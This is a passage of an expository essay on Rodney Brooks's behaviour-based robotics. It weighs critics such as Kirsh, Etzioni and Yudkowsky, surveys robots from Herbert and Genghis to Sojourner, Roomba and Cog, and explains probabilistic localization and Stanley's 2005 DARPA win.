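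Kirsh also doubted that a simple ranking of needs could control a household robot. He described a creature that opens the refrigerator and chooses what to take based on how hungry and thirsty it is at that moment. This works for a few needs, but less well for someone who would give up a dull breakfast for a voucher for a five-course lunch, or who has to balance taste, diet and comfort. Such a person compares future situations, and Kirsh thought this required concepts.

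His last example was recovery from failure. When the usual fixes don't work, a radio repairer reasons about what might be causing the fault. The robots fell back on simpler behaviour, which often kept them safe but gave them no way to distinguish between possible causes.

Brooks gave a partial answer in *Intelligence Without Reason*, which listed four things a robot might learn: a representation of the world, the calibration of its sensors and motors, how its behaviours should interact, and entirely new behaviours. His group's robots had learned the first three. One six-legged robot learned to coordinate its legs in a minute or two, after about 20 trials per leg. But no robot had learned a new behaviour, and an attempt to produce one by simulated evolution had failed. Until one could, its designer would have to supply any new behaviour needed for the coffee cup.

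### What counts as a representation

Some of the dispute was about the word "representation". Kirsh observed that Brooks's robots were full of wires carrying messages that varied with things in the world. If that is enough for a message to be a representation, Brooks used representations everywhere. If a representation has to be something that the system can combine with others to form new thoughts, he used almost none. Kirsh also described an intermediate kind, which computer vision programs use:

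| Kind of representation | What it requires | Example | Brooks's attitude, as Kirsh saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariation | A signal varies with something in the world | A sonar reading that changes with the distance to a wall | Accepted it in practice |
| Intermediate | A program works out a property explicitly for use at one stage of processing | The edges or depths in a camera image | Unclear, but avoided general-purpose versions |
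| Conceptual | The agent can apply it to other things and combine it with other concepts | "The box is at C", which the agent can compare with "the box is at B" | Rejected it |

Kirsh thought Brooks had good arguments against relying on conceptual representations but worded them so broadly that they seemed to rule out the intermediate kind too. That would be a mistake, because even picking up an object may require intermediate representations. People grip a heavy textbook differently from a paper container, and to do so they must estimate where the object's weight lies, where to put their fingers and what it is made of. Without such estimates, a robot would need an enormous table listing a grip for every combination of shape, weight and surface.

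Brooks rejected traditional representations and explicit goals, but he did allow partial models of the world. His best example was Toto, a robot programmed by Maja Mataric that built a map of an office as it wandered around. Each landmark had its own small group of state machines, linked to the groups for neighbouring landmarks. To send Toto somewhere, a higher layer activated the group for that place. The activation spread from neighbour to neighbour until it reached the group for Toto's current position, where it indicated which way to go.

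Brooks concluded that such robots could have expectations, plans and goals without representations that were central, symbolic or manipulable by the robot. His *New Approaches to Robotics* made a similar claim that also included learning.

Toto at least partly answers one of Kirsh's objections, since it could head for a place that its sensors could not detect. But it also makes Brooks's rejection of explicit goals hard to maintain, because an activated landmark at the far end of a corridor looks very much like an explicit goal, as did the stored destination in Allen. Toto could use the landmarks in its map only for getting around, not for thinking about anything else, and if several goals were active it went to the nearest. Kirsh had warned that such a simple ranking would not be enough for a creature with many desires.

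Brooks also defended representations that depend on the agent's own point of view. Philip Agre and David Chapman had written Pengi, a program that played a video game in which its character had to escape from bees. Pengi represented "the bee that is chasing me now", whichever bee that was, instead of tracking each bee separately. That is enough for running away, but telling someone else which bee to look out for tomorrow requires the objective viewpoint on Kirsh's list.

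Brooks also cited evidence from neurology. A patient known as TOB could describe a dolphin's habitat, training and military uses when shown a picture of one, but when asked in words what a dolphin was, he thought it was a fish or a bird. He had no such trouble with wheelbarrows. The researchers who studied him inferred that the brain organises meaning partly by the sense through which a person accesses it, which is hard to reconcile with the single store of facts that classical researchers favoured. The finding is less of a problem for Kirsh's position, because a healthy person can connect the picture with the word, and any theory of human intelligence has to explain how, wherever the brain keeps the information.

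The philosopher Andy Clark later suggested that the answer depends on the task. In a passage that Jordanous quotes, he predicted more evidence of inner models as tasks become "representation-hungry", meaning more concerned with distant, abstract or non-existent things. Toto fits the prediction, since Brooks's group gave it a map when they wanted it to reach distant places. Clark's view is compatible with both Brooks's account of obstacle avoidance and Kirsh's account of tea.

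### Does evolutionary time measure difficulty?

Brooks had argued that reasoning and language must be fairly simple once a creature can move and sense, because evolution produced them so quickly. Kirsh offered another explanation for the speed. Once people had language, they could pass on what they learned, so a new technique could spread within a generation, whereas a useful mutation takes many generations to spread.

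This explanation fits the most recent items on Brooks's timeline particularly well. Besides writing, he listed agriculture, dated to 19,000 years ago, and expert knowledge, dated to the last few hundred years. People with much the same brains as their ancestors produced all three, so the dates mainly show how fast culture accumulates and are not evidence that an engineer could easily add expert knowledge to a robot without language or culture.

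Kirsh's explanation also strengthens the rival reading that Brooks had considered, in which symbols were the key invention. Brooks replied that symbols work badly in robots without physical grounding, but this shows at most that symbols need grounding, not that providing it is most of the work.

Humans also did not evolve from insects. By Brooks's own dates, the first vertebrates appeared about 100 million years before the first insects. Insects and people may share old solutions to the problems of moving and sensing, but evolution did not produce humans by adding layers to an insect. Language arose in apes that already had large brains and complicated social lives, so the short time it took suggests at most that language is a small step from an ape.

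More generally, the time an evolutionary step takes need not reflect its difficulty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that intelligent life requires two unlikely steps in sequence. The first would take 100 billion years on average and the second 1,000 billion, but a planet stays habitable for only 4 billion. Nearly every planet becomes uninhabitable before both steps happen. On the rare planets where both happen, neither was much more likely to happen early than late, because the chance in any one year was tiny and almost constant. Each step therefore takes about 1.3 billion years on average, even though one is ten times as hard as the other. Anyone looking back over such a history must live on one of these rare planets, and could learn almost nothing from the dates about which step was harder.

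This applies only if the steps were very unlikely. If they were likely, the harder one would usually take longer, as Brooks assumed. Counting generations instead of years would strengthen his argument, because evolution had far more attempts at the early stages than at the late ones. Humans have had roughly 100,000 generations in 2.5 million years, and a microbe that divides once a day goes through as many in less than 300 years. But nobody knows how likely the steps were, or how strongly natural selection favoured each ability before it appeared. Brooks's argument gives some reason to take perception and movement seriously, but it can't show that the rest would be easy.

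### Complete agents that are not robots

Another critic of Brooks, Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington, argued in *Intelligence without Robots* (1993) that building robots is neither necessary nor sufficient for studying complete agents in real environments. He proposed using software environments instead, such as operating systems and databases. Experiments there cost less and need less expertise, and researchers can avoid many problems of perception and movement that he considered peripheral to AI.

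An operating system is a real environment in the sense that people use it for their own purposes and nobody designed it to suit an AI program. Files move, users log in and out, and no program has complete information about the network. *Building Softbots for UNIX* (Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, 1994) described a software robot, or softbot, named Rodney that worked in this kind of environment. Rodney acted by issuing Unix commands and sensed by reading the results. A user could ask it, for example, to watch a bulletin board for posts about bicycles, or to compress large files at midnight if nobody had changed them for a week.

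Rodney was a classical planner in many respects, but it could not assume that its information was complete. It therefore marked facts as true, false or unknown, and sometimes had to carry out part of a plan to get the information it needed for the rest. This raised a problem that the monkey planner never faced. Suppose a user wants Rodney to find and delete a file called "core-dump". An ordinary planner tries to make its goals true, so it might rename someone's paper "core-dump" and then delete it. Etzioni and colleagues solved this by separating goals that Rodney could achieve by changing the world from goals that it had to achieve by finding something out.

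Rodney could also use what it learned for more than one purpose. *UW computer scientists work to make computers smarter*, in University of Washington Magazine, describes a demonstration in which Rodney looked up a researcher's publications, found that he had worked at the University of Maryland, and traced his email address and then his phone number. When Etzioni then asked whether it knew anyone in Maryland, it gave the researcher's name and number. Allen and Toto had nothing comparable, because they stored information only in the parts that used it. By 1994, the softbot was also using the World Wide Web (Etzioni and Weld, *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*).

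One of Brooks's two reasons for insisting on bodies was that researchers cannot fool themselves in physical experiments. But in a footnote to *Intelligence Without Reason*, he conceded that researchers can simplify a physical environment too, and that this kind of self-deception may be very hard to spot. An operating system that thousands of people use may be a stricter test than a room full of painted blocks.

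Brooks's other reason was physical grounding. Rodney could open, move or delete the file that a name referred to, so its symbols were connected to files, though not to cups or liquids. Whether this is enough depends on whether perception and movement are peripheral to intelligence, as Etzioni believed, or the hardest part of it, as Brooks believed.

Etzioni's argument refutes the claim that a complete agent must be a robot, but not Brooks's complaint about abstraction. Etzioni and his colleagues had written descriptions of more than forty Unix commands for Rodney, including what each one required and did. They hoped that later softbots would learn such descriptions from experiments. Until then, people still decided in advance how the agent should understand its world, much as they had for the monkey and the bananas.

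### Could the approach cover everything?

A common response to these objections was to put a classical reasoner on top of a behaviour-based robot. Brooks rejected such hybrids, which in his view got slightly better performance from the reactive part and only postponed the failure of the reasoning part. Some people suspected that he privately accepted the need for a hybrid and was exaggerating to win converts, but he wrote that he believed the new approach could cover all of human intelligence.

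Brooks was more cautious about whether he could prove his claim, and wrote that nobody could yet say whether his approach would scale to arbitrarily complex systems. When people told him that his robots could not do some particular thing, he replied that nobody complains when a medical program can't climb mountains. This is a fair defence of a young research programme, but a weaker defence of the claim that the programme will eventually explain everything, because what it can't do is the evidence that matters for that claim.

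Brooks predicted that thought and consciousness would emerge, without anyone programming them, as robots dealt with more complex worlds. He did not explain how this would allow a robot to lay out cups for guests who had not arrived, or to use advice from someone standing on the other side of the room. Brooks's replies therefore leave Kirsh's central objection unanswered. Partial models can guide a robot to a place it can't see, but none of the robots Brooks had built could recombine information from one situation for use in another. Kirsh showed that success at insect-level tasks was no evidence that layers of simple machines would do this, though he did not show that they never could.

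Many researchers eventually adopted the combination that Brooks had rejected. Simon Parsons noted in his *Book review* (2000) of Brooks's collected papers that designs for AI agents by then commonly included behaviour-based elements, and nobody questioned this any more. Parsons expected to find subsumption somewhere in any truly intelligent system that worked in the real world, but he was not convinced that using it alone was the easiest way to build one. Seabra Lopes and Connell reported that Nils Nilsson, who had worked on Shakey, still thought three decades later that sufficiently advanced robots would need logic-based reasoning. They also reported that Brooks by then saw the real challenge as recognising objects by sight, which he considered essential to any reasonable understanding of the world.

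## What the insect robots achieved and where they stopped

In 1987 Brooks reported that he had run six layers in simulation but no more than three on a physical robot. *Building Brains for Bodies* (Brooks and Stein, 1993) reports that he and the other leaders of his next project had by then worked on more than 35 robot designs and over 100 individual machines. Four of the designs best show how far the approach went.

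### The robots that followed Allen

Tom and Jerry were two identical toy cars that Brooks's group built to show how little computing the subsumption architecture needed. Each car had three infrared sensors at the front and one at the back, and each sensor gave only a yes-or-no signal when something came within a set distance. The program had three layers and fitted on a single chip with 256 logic gates. (A gate is a circuit element that does something as simple as switching on when both its inputs are on.)

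The car's lower two layers avoided obstacles and wandered, much as Allen's did. The third drove the car towards anything that moved and suppressed the wandering during the chase. When the car caught up, the lowest layer stopped it before it hit its target. The car therefore seemed to follow people at a distance, although the program had no rule for doing so. Brooks took this to show that independent behaviours can combine without any information about each other.

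Herbert was much more ambitious. Its task was to wander through offices, find empty drink cans on people's desks and take them away. It had an arm, 30 infrared sensors and a laser scanner that measured distances up to about 3.7 metres ahead. Jonathan Connell, who programmed it, reported in *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature* that it ran more than 40 behaviours on 24 small processors.

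These behaviours sent no messages to each other and interacted only through the robot's body and its surroundings. The can finder steered Herbert until a can was in front of the arm, and then the wheels stopped. Other behaviours monitored the wheels and started the arm once the wheels had stopped. The arm searched for the can with its own sensors and moved the hand until there was a finger on either side of it. When the can broke an infrared beam between the fingers, they closed and the arm pulled back.

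This gave Herbert some useful flexibility. If a person put a can in its hand, the fingers closed and the arm pulled back just as if the robot had found the can itself. But the same physical state can have several causes. If a robot stops because someone is in its way, an arm that responds only to the wheels stopping will start searching for a can that isn't there.

Herbert did not work reliably. Erann Gat, who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and had developed a competing design, called it "very unreliable" in *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998) and wrote that there was no record of its ever completing the whole task flawlessly. Gat was not a neutral judge, and a missing record doesn't prove that a perfect run never happened, but Brooks's own account from 1990 supports this assessment. Brooks wrote that Connell had programmed Herbert to steal cans from desks, but the demonstrations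 he listed covered parts of the task: avoiding obstacles, following walls, recognising can-like objects, and finding and picking up a can in front of the robot.

A robot can often fail at a long task even if each step usually works. Suppose, for illustration, that collecting a can takes ten steps and each succeeds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The robot would complete all ten in about 35 per cent of its attempts (0.9¹⁰). Gat considered Herbert's abilities impressive even by the standards of 1998, and wrote that no other robot based on subsumption had matched them.

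Genghis, a six-legged robot that weighed one kilogram, had the narrower task of walking. Each leg had one motor to raise and lower it and another to swing it forward and backward. A raised leg automatically swung forward and then came down. Whenever one leg swung forward, the others moved back a little, which pushed the body forward because their feet were on the ground. The only central part of the walking program was a small piece that set the order in which the legs lifted. The program did not calculate the body's position or plan a path for each foot.

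Genghis clearly exceeded the three layers of 1987. Brooks listed eight abilities that successive layers added:

1. Standing up
2. Walking without any sensing
3. Adjusting to rough ground by measuring the forces on the legs
4. Using the same measurements to lift legs over obstacles
5. Switching off the adjustment to rough ground when the tilt of the body made it unhelpful
6. Lifting the feet when whiskers touched an obstacle
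7. Walking only when infrared sensors detected a person
8. Following the person by changing how far the legs on each side pushed back

According to Brooks, adding a layer never required changing the network that already worked. This is good evidence for his method of building in stages, at least for walking. He also believed that Genghis handled rough ground well because its control was distributed. That claim has less support, because he compared Genghis only with a hypothetical centrally controlled robot.

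Maja Mataric also improved Toto, the robot that mapped an office, by adding to it. The first version could build a map and use it to reach places. Mataric then added expectations about which landmark should come next, so the robot could recover when it got lost. Later she added a rough compass-based estimate of its position, which made it less likely to confuse similar places.

Toto's map recorded where certain patterns of sonar readings had occurred, whether or not a person would have noticed a landmark there. Brooks explained in *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures* that such readings only have to be repeatable. Connell had found, for example, that his robot's compass gave different directions for north in different places, but always the same direction in the same place. Such a compass is useless for drawing an accurate floor plan but can still help a robot recognise where it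 is.

### More parts, but few more abilities

Later control systems had many more parts than Allen's. Cynthia Ferrell programmed a six-legged robot with 19 motors and about 60 active sensors, and her program consisted of more than 1,500 processes running in parallel. The range of things that each robot did grew much less:

| Robot | Control system | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| Allen | Three layers | Moving around without collisions |
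| Tom and Jerry | Three layers on one chip | Chasing moving objects |
| Herbert | More than 40 behaviours | Collecting cans |
| Genghis | Eight layers | Walking, and following people |
| Toto | Networks of behaviours for moving, recognising landmarks and mapping | Finding its way around an office |
| Ferrell's robot | More than 1,500 processes | Walking |

Six of Genghis's eight layers concern standing or walking, and the other two control when and where it walks. Toto built maps and planned routes, which is level 3 in the eight-level plan Brooks drew up in 1986. None of these robots reached the top three levels, which involve reasoning about objects and carrying out plans to change the world.

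Whether the group met its two-year target of simple insect-level intelligence depends on what one expects of an insect. By 1990 one robot could walk over rough ground, another could find its way around an office, and a third could pick things up. A cockroach can walk, find its way, find food and escape from predators, all with a single body. In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, Brooks acknowledged that nothing built so far came close to what many people had dreamed of. The paper grew partly out of his group's work on how to program Attila, a robot with 10 processors and more than 150 sensors.

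The programme planned to progress from insects to people, so it also mattered whether each robot made the next one easier to build. In some respects it did. Brooks and Stein reported that repeated redesign made the hardware more robust, and many of the robots shared a programming language. But they also wrote that people who built insect-like robots, neural networks and similar systems struggled to apply what they learned from one system to the next. There was so little explicit structure that builders could rarely describe in general terms why the systems worked.

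Brooks reviewed the wider field in "From earwigs to humans" (*Robotics and Autonomous Systems*, 1997), whose title echoed Kirsh's sceptical question of six years earlier. He described the work so far as attempts to match insects at moving and navigating, with very little on handling objects. Even researchers studying social behaviour used insects as their model.

Some researchers studied artificial creatures in simulated worlds instead of building robots. In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, Brooks complained that they were usually not even aware of the problem of uncertain sensor readings.

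### What engineers kept

Meanwhile, engineers had found ways to make behaviour-based robots more dependable. Tooth, a 30-centimetre-long robot completed in 1989, searched for polystyrene cups, picked them up and carried them to a light bulb. Rocky III did something similar outdoors a year later. Gat reported that both ran many dozens of trials without failing, though he noted that Herbert, which had to find its cans with a laser vision system, had the harder task.

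In both robots, the higher layers influenced the lower ones by supplying inputs, such as a preferred direction, rather than by overriding their results. The robots' main weakness was that nobody could give them a different task without rewriting the program.

Three research groups solved this problem in much the same way at about the same time. One was Gat's, and another was that of Connell, Herbert's programmer. Each combined a behaviour-based robot with a planner, the kind of hybrid that Brooks had rejected. In Gat's terms, the design has three parts that run side by side:

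- The controller links sensors directly to motors. It contains skills such as following a wall or going through a doorway.
- The sequencer switches these skills on and off in a suitable order and responds when one of them fails.
- The deliberator does slow work, such as planning a route.

Suppose such a robot has to deliver a parcel. The deliberator picks a route. The sequencer turns the route into a series of skills, such as following the corridor wall to the third door and going through it. The controller moves the wheels and avoids people. If the door is shut, the controller detects the failure, and the sequencer can try another door or request a new route. The controller keeps running while the deliberator works, so the robot doesn't have to stand still.

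Gat explained the division by what each part remembers. The controller stores almost nothing, the sequencer keeps a record of what has happened, and the deliberator makes predictions. Stored information can go out of date. Robots that relied on old plans sometimes turned in the wrong place, and their makers had to chase them to press the emergency stop. But a robot with no memory may drive into a wall it detected a moment earlier, because sonar can bounce off a smooth wall at an angle and never return. The hybrid design keeps memory and prediction, but its fast reactions don't depend on them.

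In 1998 Gat called this arrangement the de facto standard. It gave reactive control a lasting place in robotics, though as one part of a larger system. Reactive control was also less foreign to classical AI than the debate suggested. In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, Brooks pointed out that Shakey's planner relied on simple actions, such as pushing a block, that were really tight loops between sensing and acting and did not use the robot's world model.

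Planetary exploration was another use for simple, fast control. A radio signal takes minutes to reach Mars, so nobody on Earth can steer a rover directly, and a small rover has too little power for a large computer. Ivlev, Gat and colleagues (1994) described a series of JPL prototypes that used behaviour control because it needs very little computation.

JPL's Sojourner landed on Mars in July 1997. It weighed 11.5 kilograms and had a processor that ran about 100,000 instructions per second. Wilcox and Nguyen (1997), in *Sojourner on Mars and Lessons Learned for Future Planetary Rovers*, reported that it operated for 83 Martian days, travelled about 100 metres and examined 16 sites. Human operators looked at pictures from the lander and chose the places for it to visit. On its way to such a place, the rover repeated a short cycle:

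1. It drove forward by the radius of one wheel, about 6.5 centimetres, and stopped.
2. It projected laser stripes onto the ground, and its cameras recorded where they fell. From this it calculated a small map of heights.
3. If the heights differed too much, it treated the place as a hazard and turned away from it, a little at a time, until it found a clear gap at least as wide as itself.
4. If it also had enough room to turn around, it drove past the obstacle, deleted its memory of the manoeuvre and curved back towards its goal. If the gap was narrower than that, it went straight through the middle and backed out if it met another obstacle.

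Sojourner only partly resembled Brooks's robots. It had no route planner and soon discarded what it had learned about each obstacle, but it stopped to build a model of the ground before it moved, as the older robots had done on a larger scale. It was also a single machine under daily human direction, while Brooks and Flynn had proposed swarms of robots that operated without such direction.

The rover used this autonomy sparingly. For most of the first 12 days, operators sent basic commands to turn or move a certain distance, because the ground near the lander had few obstacles. SpaceWar's *Sojourner's "Smarts" Reflect Latest in Automation* (1997) quotes Brian Wilcox of JPL as saying that the team switched on hazard avoidance when the rover left a rock named Yogi. Hazard avoidance worked among rocks and drops on later days, but Sojourner was worse at tracking its position. Its direction sensor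 drifted, and the team eventually turned the sensor off. At the end of each day's driving, operators used pictures from the lander to correct the rover's estimate of its position.

The best-known descendant of the insect robots is the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner released in 2002 by iRobot. Brooks had founded the company in 1990 with Helen Greiner and Colin Angle, who had built Genghis with him. Early Roombas had no map. They moved in spirals, followed walls and changed direction after bumping into something.

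This was good enough because cleaning a spot twice does no harm, so the robot could make up for not tracking where it had been by running longer. Suppose the robot crosses the floor completely at random, and let c be the total area it sweeps divided by the area of the floor. It then cleans a share of about 1 − e^(−c) of the floor at least once. When it has swept an area equal to the whole floor, it has cleaned about 63 per cent of it, because it has crossed some places more than once and missed others. After three times the area of the floor the share is about 95 per cent, and after five times it is about 99 per cent. A real Roomba did not move completely at random, but it also cleaned more of the floor the longer it ran.

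Few other household jobs can be done by moving at random. A robot that sets the table has to put each plate in a particular place. Even for cleaning, iRobot eventually decided that a map was worth having, and in 2015 it released the Roomba 980, which used a camera to build one. The robot could then clean in rows and continue where it had left off after recharging.

### Robots as tests of biological ideas

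Insect robots also gave biologists a way to test explanations of how animals work. Brooks wrote in 1990 that Toto's map had striking similarities to what researchers had found in the hippocampus, a part of the brain that rats use to find their way. But a resemblance noticed afterwards is weak evidence, and Mataric had not built Toto to test a theory about rats.

Barbara Webb, who began her work at the University of Edinburgh in the early 1990s, did build robots for that purpose. She wanted to know how a female cricket finds a singing male of her own species. The obvious explanation is that the cricket first recognises the right song and then works out where it is coming from. Webb tested whether a single mechanism could do both.

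A cricket's ears are on its front legs, and a tube inside the body connects them. Sound reaches each eardrum from outside and through the tube. At the pitch of the male's song, the two sounds combine so that the eardrum nearer the male vibrates more strongly. Webb imitated this with two microphones and a circuit that delayed and combined their signals. Each side had a simulated nerve cell that fired when enough sound had built up. The cell on the louder side fired first, and the robot turned that way.

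The simulated cells need short silences in the song to reset. If the syllables come too quickly, the cells can't recover in time to compare the next ones. If the syllables come too slowly, the robot rarely corrects its course. Webb's robot could reach a loudspeaker that played a suitable song but did badly when the rhythm was wrong, so it seemed to prefer the right song even though no part of it identified songs.

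This showed that a cricket could manage without a separate recogniser, but not that real crickets do. The biologists James Poulet and Berthold Hedwig reported in 2005 that live crickets do turn quickly towards individual pulses of sound, much as Webb had supposed. But after hearing the right song, the crickets also turned for a while towards sounds they would otherwise have ignored. This suggests that a separate recognition process controls the steering.

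Webb's explanation was therefore incomplete, but her robot had made it precise enough for others to test. This was useful even if robots never progressed from crickets to people. Like Beer and his colleagues, Webb was studying insects for their own sake, so her robot only had to resemble a cricket.

### Cog and the original aim

Brooks had already moved on from insect robots before his 1997 review. In 1993 he began building a humanoid robot named Cog, skipping the robots modeled on an iguana and a cat that were meant to come next.

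Brooks and Stein gave computing power as the reason. Cheap single-chip computers had made it possible for small groups to build mobile robots in the 1980s, and they thought large parallel computers could now do the same for humanoids. They expected to build several versions over five years. The one they were working on in summer 1993 was a torso fixed in place, with no arms or hearing and only black-and-white vision.

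Their chart of planned software covers September 1993 to September 1997. It includes eye movements, face recognition, reaching, grasping and taking turns in making sounds, as well as "proto language", mental rehearsal, imagination and the use of symbols. One entry refers to a theory of consciousness by Daniel Dennett, who was involved in the project. They admitted that they could "but scratch the surface" of the problems in the time available, and expected to gain more from the attempt than from the robot.

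Cog was also the most direct attempt to build high-level concepts on physical foundations. One of the group's earlier robots shows why that work was still needed. It followed moving objects by switching between two unreliable vision programs, one that tracked a blob and one that detected motion. It chased a black trash can on a string, a pink plastic flamingo and a grey notebook on a grey carpet. But Brooks noted that nothing in the program corresponded to an identifiable object, so the robot had no concept of a flamingo or of objects in general.

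Brooks and Stein proposed several steps for getting from such reactions to symbols. The robot would first learn to respond in the same way to many similar inputs. If it put all the red blocks together, for instance, an observer could say that it was sorting by colour, but "red" would not yet be a symbol for the robot. Next, the robot would trigger the same responses internally when no red block was present. Finally, language would let it use symbols to describe its own behaviour to itself.

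Lynn Stein, Brooks's co-author, had tried a simple version of the middle step on a subsumption robot. Her paper "Imagination and Situated Cognition" describes how the robot followed directions to places it had never visited by feeding imagined sensations into the programs that normally handled real ones. This goes further than the original Toto and partly answers Kirsh, who had argued that using advice requires concepts. But the robot used imagined sensations only to find its way, so the experiment did not show that the method would work for cups, guests or conversation.

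In 1999, Brooks and four colleagues described Cog's progress in "The Cog Project". Cog could follow moving objects with its eyes, find faces, reach for something it saw and imitate a person's nod. It could also turn a crank, saw wood and play with a Slinky, using simple circuits that adjusted the rhythm of its arms to the load. These were achievements in coordinating vision and movement, but they are among the less abstract entries on the chart. Cog never acquired language or reasoned with symbols. Work on it had ended by 2003, and the robot went to the MIT Museum.

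The idea that each robot animal would provide a foundation for the next, from insects up to people, remained untested beyond the insects, and Cog's results provide little evidence about whether it would have worked. Cog's builders had not first extended Genghis or Toto to do what an iguana does, and they had no working cat to build on. They also allowed that the higher levels might be much more symbolic in some experiments, which Brooks's earlier papers had resisted.

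## Why progress stopped: the competing explanations

No experiment shows directly why the programme stopped at insects, but roboticists and outside critics have proposed several explanations. Hand-wired layers may interfere with each other too much. A robot without a central model may lose track of facts it can't perceive. Builders may have been unable to carry their lessons from one robot to the next, or the whole field may have lacked an idea it needed. More than one of these could be true, but they call for different remedies, some of which researchers later tried.

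### Too many interactions

A builder who adds a layer has to consider how it will affect each existing layer. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n layers, and the two layers in any pair could interfere with each other. Allen's three layers formed 3 pairs, Genghis's eight formed 28, and twenty layers would form 190. Some faults appear only when three layers are active together, and twenty layers contain 1,140 groups of three.

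A shared model of the world reduces the number of connections between modules. If 20 modules all read from and write to one model, the builder has to get 20 connections right instead of as many as 190. But a change to the model may disrupt all 20 modules at once.

In *Selling Nonapples* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, took interactions between reflexes to be the main problem. As he understood it, few commercial systems used subsumption because it was nearly impossible to program. A programmer can easily write a reflex that lifts a leg higher when it hits something, but it is much harder to be sure that all the reflexes and the signals between them will produce sensible behaviour.

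Yudkowsky compared subsumption to a wagon builder who decides to use "nonwood" because his wooden wagon keeps catching fire. Nonwood is not a material, so the builder still has to choose one. He thought subsumption was mostly a list of things to do without, such as synchronised processes, a central planner and a model of the world. Each of these does some of the programmer's work, and the programmer has to do that work if nothing replaces them.

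His contrasting example was a programming language by Sebastian Thrun, a roboticist who had criticised subsumption. It had built-in tools for combining uncertain information, and programmers could leave gaps for the computer to fill by training on examples. Thrun used it to program a mail-delivery robot in 137 lines, with less than two hours of training. He also replaced a 5,000-line program for working out a robot's position with a 52-line program.

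The wagon comparison is not entirely fair, because Brooks did specify what his modules should do instead, with exact rules for inhibition, suppression and timing. A commenter made a similar objection, pointing out that people had built working robots this way. Yudkowsky replied that almost any idea in AI can work on a few examples, and that the deadly words are "now we just have to scale it up".

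Another commenter, who signed as Shane, had asked a roboticist at IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute, about subsumption. The roboticist had led a German team that won the robot football world cup. He said people liked the architecture because it worked really well and was the simplest way to program many things. As far as he knew, all the top teams used it. This account is second-hand, but Yudkowsky took it seriously enough to say he would wait for more evidence. It is plausible, because a football robot can usually see the ball and gets another chance after a mistake.

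The number of pairs can't be the whole explanation. Ferrell's six-legged robot walked even though it ran more than 1,500 processes, which make over a million pairs, while Herbert was unreliable with only about 40 behaviours, which make about 780. Ferrell's processes all served one activity, but Herbert had to switch between wandering, approaching, reaching and carrying. Interference probably depends less on the number of layers than on how often they have to use the same body for different purposes. That would explain why the later robots had many more parts than Allen but did few additional things.

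### Facts the sensors cannot settle

Suppose a robot delivers mail in a building where two corridors look identical at the start, but one leads to an office and the other to a staircase. If the robot's actions depend only on its current readings, it has to behave the same way in both. It can only tell the corridors apart by using the history of its movements. Yudkowsky listed this kind of case among Thrun's criticisms of subsumption.

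Remembering the last turn would be enough if the memory were reliable, but wheels slip and sensors miss doorways. Thrun and his colleagues therefore programmed robots to keep a probability for every place where they might be. In an invented example, the record of turns gives corridor A a probability of 0.8 and corridor B 0.2. The first few metres look the same in both, so readings there change nothing. Further along, A has an open door on the right where B has only wall, and the sensor reports wall. It gives that report 95 per cent of the time when there is only wall, and 10 per cent of the time when there is an open door. The program multiplies each probability by the chance of getting this reading in that corridor:

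- A: 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08
- B: 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19

It then divides both results by their sum, 0.27, so they add up to 1 again. A falls to about 0.30 and B rises to about 0.70. If a second, independent reading is also "wall", B rises to about 0.96, and the robot can turn round before it reaches the stairs.

Fox, Burgard and Thrun (2011), in *Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments*, apply this rule to every position in a building. If Bel(l) is the probability that the robot is at place l, and P(s | l) is the chance of getting reading s there, then after each reading

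new Bel(l) = α × P(s | l) × old Bel(l)

where α is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. When the robot moves, the program shifts all the probabilities by the distance travelled and spreads them out a little, because the measured distance may be wrong. In their illustration, a robot somewhere along a wall with several identical doors detects a door, which makes every place beside a door more likely. It moves a metre and detects a door again. Now most of the probability is at a single place, because only there would the robot expect two doors that far apart.

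The method needs a lot of computation. Fox and colleagues divided the floor into squares 10 to 40 centimetres across and the robot's heading into steps of 2 or 5 degrees. With 20-centimetre squares and 5-degree steps, a floor 30 metres square has about 1.6 million combinations of place and heading. The basic rule also assumes that nothing moves except the robot. This was a serious problem for Rhino and Minerva, two robots that guided visitors around museums in Bonn and Washington, because crowds blocked their sensors for long periods. So Fox and colleagues discarded readings that probably came from something not on the map.

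*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents Monte Carlo localization, a descendant of the method. It uses a set of sample positions instead of a grid, and replaces those that fit the readings badly with copies of those that fit well. It can still fail when corridors are identical. Milstein, Sánchez and Williamson reported in *Robust Global Localization Using Clustered Particle Filtering* that the ordinary version often fails in highly symmetrical buildings, because the samples for one of two equally likely places can disappear. They addressed this by keeping the samples in separate clusters.

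Toto was a behaviour-based robot that could also keep track of places beyond the range of its sensors. But it seems to have had only one current position at a time, while a probabilistic robot can keep several candidate positions until the evidence favours one. By this comparison, the insect robots lacked a common way to weigh uncertain evidence more than they lacked a map.

The best-known test of Thrun's approach was a race. In 2004 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, offered a million dollars for a vehicle that could drive itself across 142 miles of the Mojave desert. Fifteen vehicles started and none got past 5 per cent of the course. DARPA held another race in October 2005 for twice the prize, and five of the 23 vehicles finished. Stanley, a Volkswagen that Thrun's team at Stanford had converted, won in just under 6 hours and 54 minutes.

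Yudkowsky pointed out that the race met the conditions Brooks's side asked for. It took place in the real world and in real time, with imperfect sensors, and the teams learned the exact route only two hours beforehand. *Stanley* (Thrun, Montemerlo and colleagues, 2006) describes how the car worked. One program estimated the car's position, direction and speed 100 times a second from satellite positioning, motion sensors and wheel measurements. Others mapped the ground using lasers, a camera and radar, and a planner used the results to choose a path and a speed.

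Like the insect robots, Stanley had no master process, and its roughly 30 modules ran in parallel, each at its own pace. Yudkowsky had listed these features among those that made subsumption so hard to program. Thrun and colleagues avoided much of the difficulty by sending information in only one direction, from sensors to motors, and by assigning each important fact to a single module, so that all the others received consistent values. Stanley's victory therefore counts against doing without a shared model, but hardly at all against decentralised control.

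The race was a narrower test than Yudkowsky's account suggests. DARPA supplied the route as a list of 2,935 points, so the cars mainly had to find the road and avoid obstacles. Probabilistic models made robots much better at navigation, but they did not produce human-level intelligence either. Stanley, like Allen, had no concept of a cup or a guest. The lack of a central model can therefore explain why subsumption lost ground in robotics, but not why nobody managed to extend the work on robots to reasoning.

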